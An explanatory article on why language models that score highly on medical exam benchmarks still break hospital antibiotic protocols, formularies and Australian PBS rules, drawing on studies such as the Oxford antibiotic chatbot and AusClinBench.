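# Language models that do well on medical benchmarks but break clinical protocols and formularies

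## Medical benchmarks, clinical protocols and formularies

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and produce text in reply to a question. Patients ask health questions to chatbots that run on these models. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week do this with ChatGPT alone. Some hospitals and clinics also use the models for clinical decision support, which is software that advises clinicians on a particular patient and leaves the decision to them.

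Developers and researchers compare models using medical benchmarks, which are fixed sets of medical questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The leading models now correctly answer more than 95% of questions from doctors' licensing examinations. At work, a clinician must also choose a treatment that is safe for the particular patient, follows local protocols, and uses drugs that the hospital or national scheme supplies. Models with high benchmark scores still make mistakes on all three requirements.

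### Examination questions and rubrics

MedQA is the standard exam-style benchmark. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, took its 12,723 English questions from real and mock United States medical licensing exams, and added sets from mainland China and Taiwan. A typical question gives a vignette, a short description of a patient, and asks for something like the most likely diagnosis or the most appropriate treatment. Only one of the four options, the keyed answer, earns the mark, so blind guessing gets about 25%.

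In one of their examples, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days. He had unprotected sex on a recent trip, his urine shows signs of white blood cells, and a urine culture (a laboratory attempt to grow bacteria from the sample) was negative. The options for the most likely cause are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis, and the answer key lists chlamydia as correct.

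The best system Jin and colleagues tested in 2020 answered 36.7% of the English *MedQA* test questions correctly. Vals AI, a company that tests other companies' models, ranked OpenAI's o1 first on its April 2026 *MedQA* leaderboard with 96.52%. GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were less than 0.2 points behind. Since o1 dates from 2024, newer models had not raised the top score in more than a year, and Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new releases for this reason. It also warns that the questions have been public since 2020 and may have been in the models' training text, so o1 could have answered some of them from memory.

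In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, the model writes a free-text answer to a health conversation, and the answer is scored against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. A model grader, which is a second language model (here GPT-4.1), reads each answer and marks every criterion as met or not met. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available.

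Under this rule, points for desirable items can offset the penalty for harmful ones. Suppose a rubric has four desirable items worth 10, 8, 7 and 5 points, and one harmful item worth −6. An answer that contains all four desirable items and the harmful one scores 24 out of 30, or 80%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a HealthBench score of 58.3 out of 100 for the model, OpenAI's current flagship, and 57.0 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI measured both scores itself and corrected them for length, because longer answers have more chances to meet a positive criterion. An answer loses points for every desirable item it leaves out, so a score of 58 does not mean that 42% of the answers were wrong. OpenAI thinks HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, beyond which further differences mean little. Disagreement among the physicians who graded answers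 may be part of the noise. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), 94.1% of the cases that physicians graded have exactly two graders, so most disagreements have no third grader to break the tie.

OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional, a newer set of tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot. Astra scores 64.7 on it. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), who built the set, also had physicians answer every task. They matched specialists to the subject and gave the physicians web access and no time limit. GPT-5.4, an older model running in OpenAI's product for clinicians, scored higher than the physicians.

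### Who writes the rules

A clinical practice guideline is a published set of treatment recommendations from a national body or professional society. An expert panel reviews the evidence, weighs benefits against harms and often grades the strength of each recommendation. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, gathered 6,115 documents from health departments, hospitals, medical societies and guideline platforms. They dropped the less rigorous ones and everything from before 2015, which left 3,418 guidelines, containing 32,155 recommendations, from nine countries and regions and two international organisations.

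A clinical protocol is the set of treatment rules that a particular hospital, clinic network or service requires its staff to follow. It usually specifies the drug, the dose, the number of days and the tests to order first. Hospital staff often write one by adapting a national guideline.

A formulary is the list of medicines that a hospital, insurer or national scheme supplies or pays for, with any conditions on their use. In a hospital, a committee of doctors and pharmacists normally chooses the medicines based on their effectiveness, safety and price, and on whether the hospital already stocks an equivalent. For example, a medicine may be allowed only at a specialist's request, or only after a cheaper drug has failed. A recommendation is off-formulary if the medicine is not on the applicable formulary, or if the patient does not meet the conditions for its use.

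Whether a drug's use is off-label is separate from whether a hospital's formulary includes it. A regulator licenses a drug for stated conditions, doses and age groups, and a doctor who prescribes it outside them is using it off-label. American doctors commonly prescribe low doses of the antidepressant amitriptyline off-label for nerve pain, and a hospital can include it on its formulary for that purpose. A new antibiotic may be licensed for bladder infections even though the hospital has decided not to buy it. A model could therefore give the licensed uses of every drug correctly and still be wrong about the formulary.

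Some of the variation between places has medical causes. Bacteria in one city may resist an antibiotic that still works in the next, and a small clinic may have no laboratory to run the test that a university hospital's protocol requires. Other variation comes from budgets and purchasing contracts, or from experts reading thin evidence differently, as with nitrofurantoin, a common antibiotic for bladder infections. British advice is generally to avoid it when kidney function falls below 45 on the usual scale, while the American Geriatrics Society sets the limit at about 30 on a slightly different measure. For a patient at 38, it could be correct to avoid the drug in London and to prescribe it in Boston.

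The rules also change at different speeds. Australia's national subsidy scheme publishes a new schedule every month, the World Health Organization revises its model list of essential medicines every two years, and a hospital pharmacy can swap one drug for another overnight in a shortage. Guidelines tend to last for years, but new ones keep appearing. In Tan and colleagues' collection, the yearly number of recommendations generally rose from 2015 to 2022 and then fell. A model's training text stops at some date, and it probably never included the many hospital protocols kept on internal websites.

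### Five ways for a recommendation to fail

An invented patient helps distinguish the possible failures. She is 76 and has a bladder infection, with burning and frequent urination but no fever. Her kidney function, estimated from a blood test, is 25, compared with about 100 in a healthy young adult. She takes ramipril and spironolactone for her heart, both of which raise blood potassium.

Her hospital, also invented, has a formulary that lists nitrofurantoin, trimethoprim and cefalexin without conditions. It lists fosfomycin only for infections where a culture has shown resistance to the other drugs, and it does not list pivmecillinam. For patients with kidney function below 30, the protocol calls for a urine culture before the first dose, then seven days of cefalexin at a reduced dose.

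| What goes wrong | Example for this patient | What a checker needs in order to notice |
|---|---|---|
| The drug is not on the formulary | Pivmecillinam | The formulary |
| The drug is listed, but the patient does not meet the conditions | Fosfomycin, before any culture result | The conditions in the formulary, and her laboratory results |
| The advice departs from the protocol | Cefalexin at the reduced dose, for fourteen days | The protocol |
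| The advice is unsafe for this patient | Nitrofurantoin or trimethoprim | Her kidney function, allergies and current medicines |
| Needed care is missing | The right course of cefalexin, with no urine culture | A list of what she needed |

Both unsafe drugs are on the formulary without conditions. Nitrofurantoin has to collect in the urine to work. Weak kidneys pass too little of it into the urine, and the rest builds up in the body, where it can damage nerves. Trimethoprim raises potassium, and combined with her two heart drugs, it could raise potassium enough to disturb her heartbeat. A drug she was allergic to would belong in the same row of the table. A check against the formulary alone would therefore approve the most dangerous answers in the table and reject pivmecillinam, a standard treatment for this infection in Scandinavia.

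In research on medical mistakes, an error of commission is recommending something inappropriate or harmful, and an error of omission is failing to recommend something the patient needs. The missing culture is an error of omission, and every other example in the table is an error of commission. The rows overlap because leaving out the culture also breaks this hospital's protocol, so researchers have to state whether they count such an answer once or twice.

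### What an examination question leaves out

This woman's case could easily be made into a MedQA question. The vignette would give her age, symptoms, medicines and kidney function, and the options would be four antibiotics, with cefalexin as the correct answer. A model that chose nitrofurantoin would get it wrong, so the question would test one real point of safety, but very little else in the table.

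Multiple-choice options are one reason benchmarks can miss these errors. A model that would propose pivmecillinam in an open-ended answer can't do so unless the question writer included it. The answer is a single letter, so it can't show whether the model would prescribe a fourteen-day course or forget to order a culture. Jin and colleagues also deleted one wrong option at random from each American question to comply with copyright rules, and in some questions that may well have been the tempting one.

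MedQA vignettes include the facts that decide the answer, because the people who wrote them knew the answer, so a model can do very well on them without ever having to notice that a fact is missing. They also include irrelevant details. For example, a young man with chlamydia also has diabetes, and his mother has arthritis. In a clinic, a patient's kidney result may be in last month's blood tests and their spironolactone prescription in a cardiologist's letter, so someone has to look for these facts or ask about them.

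Licensing examinations deliberately leave out local rules because each question needs one right answer for every candidate in the country. Jin and colleagues had two doctors check 100 of the American questions against 18 widely used textbooks, and the doctors found enough evidence in the books to answer 88 of the questions. Doctors cannot learn from a textbook, however, whether a given hospital stocks pivmecillinam.

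HealthBench closes part of this gap. The model has to name the drug itself and loses points for omissions, and a rubric can also penalise bad advice. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench criteria to 3,474 of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results, and about 30% of the criteria described content to avoid. But *ClinConsensus* describes HealthBench's conversations as "globally framed", so there is usually no particular hospital whose formulary could apply.

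*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench does not formally link its rubrics to medical evidence, so it is unclear whether guidelines support an answer scored as "correct". *Position* (2026) partly answers this objection for HealthBench Professional. A language model checked 985 clinical criteria against authoritative guidelines, and people then inspected its work. The guidelines supported 881 of the criteria (about 89%) and contradicted 28, so the objection looks weaker for this newer benchmark than for the original. The check does not show whether the criteria fit local rules, since a criterion can agree with one country's guideline and conflict with a hospital's protocol in another.

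Benchmark developers know about the problem. In its June 2026 post, OpenAI lists "not tailoring to local healthcare context" among the failures that its physician reviewers look for. It reports that GPT-5.5 Instant showed this failure less often than older models did, and less often than physicians who wrote their own answers with web access and unlimited time. Doctors, too, miss local context when they answer from a distance. However, the finding comes from the company that makes the model, and "local healthcare context" is a much looser standard than a formulary. Researchers can directly measure how closely benchmark scores track safety, as they did with specialist consultation cases.

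An obvious remedy is to give the model the rules. Retrieval does this by finding passages in a chosen source, such as a hospital's guidelines, and adding them to the question. The systems that Jin and colleagues tested in 2020 already did this, with one component to search textbooks and another to read the results. With retrieval, a model could recommend cefalexin for the invented patient even if its training text had never included her hospital's protocol. But the search can miss the right passage or return last year's version, and the protocol doesn't include her potassium level. In an Australian test of prescribing and subsidy rules, most errors on local rules disappeared once the model was given the relevant rule, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model had the rule.

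### Broken rules and harmed patients

Breaking a local rule does not always harm anyone. If a model recommends pivmecillinam for the invented patient and the hospital doesn't stock it, the pharmacist will probably call the prescriber, who will prescribe something else an hour later. The drug would probably have cured her if the hospital had stocked it. Many formulary decisions are about price, and a model that ignores them costs the hospital money but leaves the patient no worse off. Rules can also be out of date, in which case an answer that breaks them may be better than one that follows them.

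How far this excuses a model depends on the setting. Where a pharmacist checks every prescription, prescribing an unavailable drug is a nuisance. In a rural clinic with one nurse and few medicines, it can leave a patient untreated for a day or lead a family to pay for a drug it cannot afford. Some restrictions also protect people other than the patient. Fosfomycin would probably work for this woman, so a reviewer who looks only at her outcome would find nothing wrong with the prescription, but the hospital restricts the drug so that it will still work for someone whose infection resists everything else.

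Following the protocol does not guarantee safety either. Suppose the hospital's protocol had required nitrofurantoin for every woman with a bladder infection, with no exception for weak kidneys. A model that followed it would get full marks for adherence and give this patient a drug that could injure her. Evaluators need to count adherence and harm separately, and a clinician needs to judge harm from the patient's details as well as the protocol.

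## Antibiotic advice tested against one hospital's guidelines

Doctors often have to choose an antibiotic before they know which bacterium is causing the infection. A laboratory must first grow the bacteria from a sample and test different drugs on them, which typically takes 24 to 72 hours, according to *A custom GPT-based model for the automated analysis and interpretation*, a paper on using a language model to read the results. A seriously ill patient can't wait that long, so the doctor starts with the drug most likely to work and changes it later if necessary.

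The drug most likely to work depends on the local bacteria. Because of resistance, trimethoprim might fail to kill the bacteria in 10% of patients with bladder infections in one city and 35% in another. A broad-spectrum antibiotic, which kills many kinds of bacteria, would work for more patients in both cities. But heavy use of these drugs helps resistant bacteria spread, so the drugs then work for fewer people.

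Hospitals try to settle this trade-off in advance. Their infection specialists look at resistance in samples from the hospital's patients and write guidelines that name a drug, dose and duration for each infection, with alternatives for patients with allergies or weak kidneys. These documents are clinical protocols, although hospitals usually call them guidelines.

### The Oxford chatbot

In *An antibiotic chatbot*, Eyre, Corrigan and colleagues (2026) tested whether retrieval can make a model follow a hospital's guidelines. They built a chatbot that answers questions using the infection guidelines of Oxford University Hospitals.

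The chatbot's software combines two ways of searching the guidelines. Keyword matching looks for sections that share words with the question. This works well for drug names but can fail when a doctor writes "kidney infection" and the guideline says "pyelonephritis". The second method uses an embedding model, which turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. The software then picks the sections whose lists are closest to the question's. Eyre and colleagues used an embedding model made for medical text.

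The chatbot's answers come from gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. The Oxford team ran it locally, which lets a hospital keep patients' details on its own computers. When the guidelines don't cover a question, the chatbot is supposed to advise the user to ask a specialist. Eyre and colleagues also tried a version that divides the work into several stages. It took a median of 15 seconds to answer, compared with 12 for the single-stage version.

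The researchers first gave the single-stage chatbot 200 simulated clinical questions, and it answered 186. A model grader marked 162 of the answers as fully correct, 14 as partially correct and 10 as incorrect.

Eyre and colleagues report a success rate of 87%, or 162 of the 186 questions the chatbot attempted. Out of all 200 questions, the rate is 81%. The lower figure is better for comparing systems, because a system could raise the higher one by declining every hard question. For a hospital, though, a declined question is much less worrying than a wrong answer, because the doctor knows to ask somebody else. On 10 questions, 5% of the total, the chatbot gave wrong advice when it could have declined to answer.

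The team also asked two models the simulated questions without giving them the guidelines:

| System | Fully correct answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b with the Oxford guidelines | 162 of 200 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 without them | 92 of 200 | 46% |
| gpt-oss-20b without them | 21 of 186 | 11% |

The third row's different denominator hardly matters, because gpt-oss-20b would have reached only 35 out of 200 even with 14 more correct answers. The first and third rows use the same model, so the guidelines must account for nearly all of the difference between them.

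GPT-5.4 is a far more capable model, and in OpenAI's product for clinicians it outscored physicians on HealthBench Professional. *Antibiotic Chatbot Shows Promise but Safety Gaps Remain*, a report on the study by the medical publisher EMJ, says the researchers also prompted GPT-5.4 to give locally relevant advice. It still answered fewer than half of the questions fully correctly. A much weaker model did better because it was given the relevant guideline pages. GPT-5.4 might well have beaten it with the same pages, so this result doesn't make the smaller model the better choice for a hospital.

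### How bad is an answer that is not fully correct?

The score measures adherence to Oxford's guidelines and is a poor measure of harm. An answer can fall short of "fully correct" because it names a drug that another good hospital would use, because it gives seven days where Oxford gives five, or because the drug would injure the patient. The table therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.4 gave dangerous advice 54% of the time.

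*Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a 2026 review, describes an older test in which Maillard and colleagues tried GPT-4 on 44 real patients. The model's choice of first treatment was appropriate in 64% of cases, while 16% of its recommendations were potentially harmful. Some of these relied on drugs that would not have worked against the patient's bacteria, and others left out a procedure to deal with the source of the infection, such as draining an abscess. A 16% rate of potential harm is bad, but it is less than half the 36% of cases in which the first treatment was not appropriate.

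The model grader is another reason for caution, because it could pass an answer with the wrong number of days or fail one that expresses the right dose in an unusual way. The Oxford team therefore ran a second test with 66 questions written by people, and at least two infection specialists reviewed the answers. The guidelines covered 57 of these questions. The specialists rated 46 of the 57 answers (81%) as fully correct and 10 of the other 11 as partially correct. The multi-stage version got 84% fully correct, or about two more answers.

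People and the model grader found similar rates, which is mildly reassuring, but they scored different questions. With only 57 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 89%. The two extra correct answers from the multi-stage version could easily be luck.

EMJ reports that about 86% of the answers to these human-written questions contained nothing incorrect. If this refers to the 57 covered questions, most of the imperfect answers contained a mistake (about eight), and only about three were merely incomplete. Some of the mistakes were in extra information the chatbot included, and involved inappropriate antibiotics and wrong doses. A doctor who asked only which drug to use might get the right drug along with a wrong dose.

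### Where retrieval breaks down

The Oxford chatbot did worse on complex cases, such as those involving patients with weak kidneys. The invented woman with a bladder infection and a kidney function of 25 helps to explain why. Her hospital's guidelines might describe bladder infections in one section and list reduced doses for weak kidneys in another. The search might return only the first section, and the model would then recommend cefalexin at the full dose. Even with both sections, the model might read the wrong line of the dosing table.

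The first of these is a search problem, which a hospital can fix without changing the model. Enda, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents*, measured how much a better search can help. They installed Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, on the closed network of Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan and asked it 180 questions about documents that included hospital manuals, clinical guidelines and the national fee schedule.

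With no documents, the model answered 10.7% of the questions correctly, although it had scored 480 out of 500 on Japan's 2026 medical licensing examination. When the software ran a single keyword search and gave the model the top ten passages, accuracy rose to 81.3%. It reached 97.2% when the model could run its own searches, try other words if a search found nothing, open documents, and run code over the whole collection.

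Almost all of the last improvement came from questions that required filtering or counting, such as finding every billing category with a stay of 30 days or longer. Accuracy on these rose from 16.7% with the single search to 87.8%. Ten passages are not enough to answer a question that depends on fifty. Some antibiotic questions are similar. To find out which oral drugs are safe for the woman with weak kidneys, a model may have to check every drug's entry. Letting the model search repeatedly would therefore probably help with complex antibiotic cases too, but Enda and colleagues did not test any. Their own developers wrote the questions, a program graded the answers, and many of the documents had nothing to do with treatment.

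*Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship using a retrieval-augmented generation large language model* describes a chatbot that draws on the antibiotic guide of a hospital in São Paulo. Health professionals rated its usability as good to excellent, but more of them than expected did not trust its answers. The researchers attributed this to complex cases and to the chatbot's failure to retrieve all of the protocols.

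Retrieval has a different problem with questions the guidelines don't cover. Nine of the 66 human-written questions in Oxford were out of scope, and the chatbot recognised only five of them. With so few questions, the true recognition rate could be as low as 27% or as high as 81%. Even 81% would be poor for a safety feature, because a doctor is most likely to need a specialist when the guidelines have no answer.

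The search method may be part of the cause. An embedding search ranks sections by how similar they are to the question, so one always comes first, even when none is relevant. If a doctor asks about a rare infection, the model may receive a page about a common one with similar symptoms and base its answer on it. A hospital could tell the chatbot to decline more readily, but it would then also decline more questions it could have answered. The chatbot had already declined 14 of the 200 simulated questions.

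### Adding rules and past cases

*Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* (2026) tested a system for pneumonia patients in Beijing that gives the model patient data as well as guidelines. The test used the records of real patients at two hospitals, and the model had to pick out the relevant facts from doctors' admission notes and seven laboratory measures of liver and kidney function.

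The system gives the model three kinds of material. It searches earlier patients' records for the five most similar cases and shows which antibiotics those patients received. It retrieves facts from Chinese pneumonia guidelines, which the researchers had converted into a network of short statements, for example that a drug is unsuitable for people with a certain condition. It also adds physicians' rules on how treatment should vary with the severity of the illness, which bacteria the drugs must cover, which drugs must not be combined, and what to do when the liver or kidneys work poorly.

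The researchers call these rules "constraints", but they are instructions in the prompt, which the model can fail to follow. The only automatic check the paper describes on the finished answer is of its format. If the software can't read the answer, the model tries again, up to five times. A stricter design would use ordinary software to compare each recommended dose with the patient's kidney results and block any dose above the limit.

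To score the system, the researchers compared its drugs with a reference treatment for each patient. Two respiratory physicians had decided on these treatments after reviewing the records. The main measure, F1, combines precision (the share of recommended drugs that are in the reference) with recall (the share of reference drugs that the model recommended):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

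If the reference is levofloxacin alone and the model recommends levofloxacin plus ceftriaxone, precision is 0.5, recall is 1, and F1 is about 0.67. The researchers averaged this over all patients. In a stricter version, a drug counted only if the dose, frequency and route were also right, with a 5% tolerance on the dose.

The best results came from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that is now well behind the leading ones. The researchers also removed one component at a time to see how much each contributed. These are the F1 scores for 70 patients at the first hospital:

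| Version | Drug | Drug and dosing |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Without the guidelines | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Without the physicians' rules | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Without the similar past cases | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 0.49 | 0.41 |

The full system clearly outperformed the model alone. The differences between the middle rows are small for a sample of 70 patients, but they suggest that past cases helped most and the guidelines least. If so, the system improved mainly by imitating what local doctors usually prescribe, which is useful when they prescribe well. If they prescribe too many broad-spectrum drugs, the system will probably do the same, and its score may not fall, because the reference treatments started from those doctors' orders. The researchers acknowledge that local preferences influenced these orders and that the references are not an absolute standard.

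The prompt also contained a list of drugs, sorted by how commonly doctors use them. Such a list could help keep a model's advice within a hospital's formulary. The researchers warn that the order may have biased the model, presumably towards the drugs at the top.

For external validation, which tests a system on patients from outside the place where it was developed, the researchers used 98 patients from the second hospital. F1 was 0.86 for the drug and 0.85 with dosing, compared with 0.42 and 0.31 for DeepSeek-V3 alone. The system did better than it had where it was developed, which is unusual. The researchers attribute this to simpler and less varied prescriptions at the second hospital, and the prescribing data are consistent with that explanation. Quinolones, the family that includes levofloxacin, made up 79 of the 110 antimicrobial drugs in that group. A program that recommended a quinolone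 to everybody could have named the right family for as many as 79 of the 98 patients. Both hospitals are in Beijing, so the result is weak evidence that the system would work in a city with different patterns of resistance.

Respiratory physicians then reviewed 45 of the system's errors. They judged 43 to be safe but not the best choice, and two to be potentially unsafe. This is much better than the F1 scores alone would suggest, but two out of 45 is a share of the reviewed errors, not a rate per patient. In both unsafe cases, the system did not take enough account of the patient's liver or kidney function, even though it had the laboratory results and rules for using them. Average F1 for drug and dosing was also lower for patients with liver or kidney problems (0.71) than for the others (0.79), although with so few patients this difference could be chance. The records lacked reliable body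 weights, so the test could not fully assess weight-based doses.

### Comparisons with specialists and other doctors

A 5% error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often people make the same mistakes. *Evaluating chain-of-thought prompting in a GPT chatbot for BCID2 interpretation and stewardship* compares a different chatbot, built on GPT-4, with a hospital's antimicrobial stewardship team, the specialists who oversee antibiotic use. The chatbot advised on patients with bacteria in their blood, using the results of a rapid test that identifies the bacterium. The researchers had given it both the hospital's own guidelines and published ones, according to a later review, *Evolution of technology and disparities in antimicrobial stewardship*.

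Overall, 13% of the chatbot's recommendations were harmful or inadequate, compared with 4% of the team's. Evaluators rated 63% of the chatbot's antibiotic treatment choices as optimal, compared with 94% of the team's. The chatbot's harmful answers included drugs that did not cover all the likely bacteria and, again, wrong dose adjustments for patients with weak kidneys. Another 15 of its 43 non-optimal treatment recommendations used a broader antibiotic than necessary, which encourages resistance.

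GPT-4 is several generations old, so a current model would probably do better. The specialists are also a demanding comparison, because doctors with no special training in infection write most of a hospital's antibiotic prescriptions. Without a chatbot, those doctors may have to search a long PDF of guidelines.

Eolas Medical, a company that sells guideline software to hospitals, describes a simulation in *AI in Healthcare*. It randomly assigned 45 clinicians to use a hospital's PDF guidelines, its ordinary guideline app, or its AI assistant, which retrieves answers only from the hospital's antibiotic guidelines. A prescription counted as wrong if it had any error in the drug, route, dose or duration, or if the clinician failed to consider local resistance. The group with the AI assistant made no errors, while the other two groups made six and eight.

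This is the most favourable result for retrieval so far, and it measures what clinicians prescribed with the tool's help, which matters more than what a chatbot wrote. But the company tested its own product at a single site on simulated cases. If the groups were equal in size, 15 people used the assistant, and 15 error-free prescriptions are still compatible with a true error rate of about one in five.

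## Prescribing and subsidy rules in Australia

The Oxford guidelines apply in one group of hospitals, whereas Australia has a national formulary, the Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme (PBS), which lists the medicines that the federal government subsidises. An independent committee compares each medicine's effectiveness and cost with those of the alternatives before advising whether to subsidise it, according to the PBS's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The PBS rules are public, unlike many hospital protocols, so models may well have been trained on them.

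### Conditions on a subsidised medicine

*Constraints on prescribers* describes three categories of restriction under the Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme (PBS). A doctor can prescribe an unrestricted medicine for any therapeutic use, but a restricted one only for specified uses. An authority-required medicine also needs approval, and the doctor must declare, usually by phone, the circumstances that justify it. The PBS also limits the quantity on each prescription and the number of repeats.

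Many authority-required medicines have a quicker route called streamlined authority. The schedule gives a code for each set of conditions. The doctor decides whether the patient meets them and, if so, writes the code on the prescription. According to Services Australia's *Authority required (STREAMLINED) items in the Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme (PBS)*, the agency doesn't assess eligibility for these medicines, but it rejects a pharmacist's claim if the code is wrong or missing. If the patient doesn't meet the conditions, the doctor has to write a prescription outside the PBS, with no exemptions.

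Under the listing rules on the Federal Register of Legislation (2022), the PBS subsidised febuxostat for chronic gout only if the patient could not take allopurinol, an older drug, because of a contraindication, a past hypersensitivity reaction or an intolerance. If a model recommended febuxostat for a man who had never tried allopurinol and had no reason to avoid it, the drug would probably work, but under those rules he would have to pay the full price.

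One drug can have several sets of conditions. In the Federal Register of Legislation's *National Health (Listing of Pharmaceutical Benefits) Instrument 2024* (2025), the anti-nausea drug granisetron has one entry for patients having chemotherapy and another, with its own streamlined code, for those having radiotherapy. A model therefore has to match the drug, the reason for using it and the code.

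Mistakes can also be expensive for doctors. *Medicare Under The Microscope* (2026), an article by the Australian law firm Gilchrist Connell, reports that individual practitioners had to repay $27 million in the last financial year after government reviews and audits. The total covers both the PBS and Medicare, the public insurance scheme that pays for doctors' services. It is a small fraction of the $52 billion the two schemes cost each year.

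### What AusClinBench measures

Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, tested how well 28 models know Australian rules. He is a general practitioner and a researcher at Monash University in Melbourne, and he wrote all 142 questions himself from official schedules and guidelines. The models answered them between July and October 2026. These are the average results when they saw only the question:

| Subject | Questions | Correct answers, all models |
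|---|---|---|
| PBS authority rules | 24 | 56.0% |
| Medicare billing | 52 | 64.8% |
| Doctors' legal and professional obligations | 13 | 77.7% |
| Signs that a patient needs urgent care | 20 | 79.3% |
| Immunisation and screening | 33 (28 scored here) | 87.6% |

Each question describes a short scenario and has one answer that a reader can check against a published rule. In one question, a practice wants to quote three genuine Google reviews on its website, and the model must answer whether this is legal and give the maximum fine for an individual. The correct answer is that it is illegal and the maximum fine is $60,000.

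The model fills in a form, and ordinary software compares every field with the answer key. A model gets no credit if it correctly says the practice can't publish the reviews but gives the wrong fine. This scoring is harsh, but it avoids the doubts about model graders that apply to HealthBench and the Oxford test. The form also lets the model decline to answer.

Every model got each question twice, first alone and then with the governing clause, which is the text of the rule behind the answer key. Epstein used the pair of answers to work out why a model had failed:

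| Question alone | With the rule | Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Correct | 2,607 |
| Wrong | Right | Recall failure | 684 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Reasoning failure | 81 |
| Right | Wrong | Distracted by the rule | 26 |

The table leaves out pairs in which the model declined the question alone. It also leaves out ten questions for which any useful clause would state the answer, and five for which the guideline has no settled answer.

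At least one answer was wrong in 791 of the 3,398 pairs, and 684 of those (86%) were recall failures. Models gave 765 wrong answers when they were given only the question, and the same models corrected 89% of these when they were also given the rule.

Some clauses contain the answer, which could inflate this result. The clause about advertising includes the $60,000 fine, so a model only has to copy the number. Only 12 of the 28 models answered that question correctly without the clause, and all 28 did with it. Epstein found a key value word for word in the clauses for 37 questions. Recall failures made up 92% of failures on those questions and 81% on the others, so copying explains only a small part of the result.

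Reasoning failures are harder to count. An earlier release had 168, but many were correct answers worded differently from the key, such as "the entire limb" instead of "entire_limb". Epstein rewrote eleven questions to offer fixed options, and the number fell to 77 in the next release. Some of that fall may be because choosing from a list is easier than writing an answer.

Some reasoning failures are clearly real. One clause allows an exception in "exceptional circumstances", but 13 of the 28 models answered that no exception applies even when given the clause. Supplying the clause barely helped, as the number of models that answered correctly rose only from 11 to 15. A model could make the same kind of mistake with a prescribing rule that has an exception for patients with weak kidneys.

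The 26 distracted pairs, 0.8% of the total, are too few to interpret, because 2.8% of one model's results changed when Epstein ran it twice under identical conditions.

### Accuracy and confident errors

Scores on the question alone ranged from 51.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, an old Meta model, to 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. Six of the 28 models show the spread:

| Model | Correct | Confident errors | Declined |
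|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92.7% | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.9% | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.6% | 18.2% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 23.5% | 14.7% |
| Mistral Large | 59.6% | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.5% | 47.8% | 0.7% |

Kimi K2.6 did very well on Japan's medical licensing examination in the Hokkaido study, but it got more than a third of these questions wrong or declined to answer them. Small differences near the top of the table mean little, since Epstein could not statistically separate Astra Pro from Claude Fable 5.1 with 137 scored questions per model.

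A confident error here is any wrong answer a model gives when it could have declined. Epstein uses the rate of these errors as his main safety measure because, as in the Oxford test, a declined question is less worrying than a wrong answer. Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large have almost the same accuracy, but Mistral Large made far more confident errors (40.4%, against 23.5% for Kimi K2.6). In a clinic where someone checks the declined questions, Kimi K2.6 would be safer.

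A model could reduce its rate to zero by declining every question, so the rate is only useful alongside accuracy. The rate also gives a wrong answer about an advertising fine the same weight as a wrong answer about sending a child to hospital. Nobody checked whether the models declined the right questions. The word "confident" is misleading, since the test didn't measure how sure a model was.

Epstein's instructions may have discouraged models from declining. They told models to decline "when the current Australian rules genuinely do not let you answer". A model that was unsure of a rule could have concluded that it should answer because the rule itself was clear. But the same sentence also told models not to guess. Asking models to decline whenever they were unsure might have produced fewer confident errors.

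The instructions do not explain the results on the five immunisation questions where the guideline gives no directive. The models should have declined to give one, but 115 of their 140 answers (82%) gave a directive. A doctor reading one of these answers would not know that the guideline had left the choice to clinical judgement. Five questions on one subject are too few to estimate how often this happens elsewhere, but Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, found a similar tendency with a different clinical benchmark. All 16 systems it tested were too ready to give a definite answer when the patient's record was not enough to settle the case.

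### Wrong codes, old rules and foreign rules

The models did worst on PBS authority rules. Even Astra Pro answered only 19 of the 24 questions correctly (79.2%), while it scored at least 92% in every other subject. There were too few questions for Epstein to establish that the PBS rules are harder than the Medicare billing rules, but the models clearly did worse on the PBS rules than on the other three subjects.

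One five-option question asked for a PBS authority code. None of the 28 models chose the option marked correct, although random guessing would have led five or six to choose it. Epstein took some of the wrong options in his rewritten questions from models' earlier mistakes, which may have made models more likely to choose them. The answer key could also be wrong. Only two of 27 models chose the keyed answer when given the governing clause, but that clause did not contain enough information to work out the code.

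A doctor would rarely ask a model for a code, because prescribing software already supplies most of these details. Epstein, who uses such software at work, thinks the main risk is an assistant that contradicts the software. No clinicians took the test, so nobody knows whether 56% is better or worse than a doctor would score from memory.

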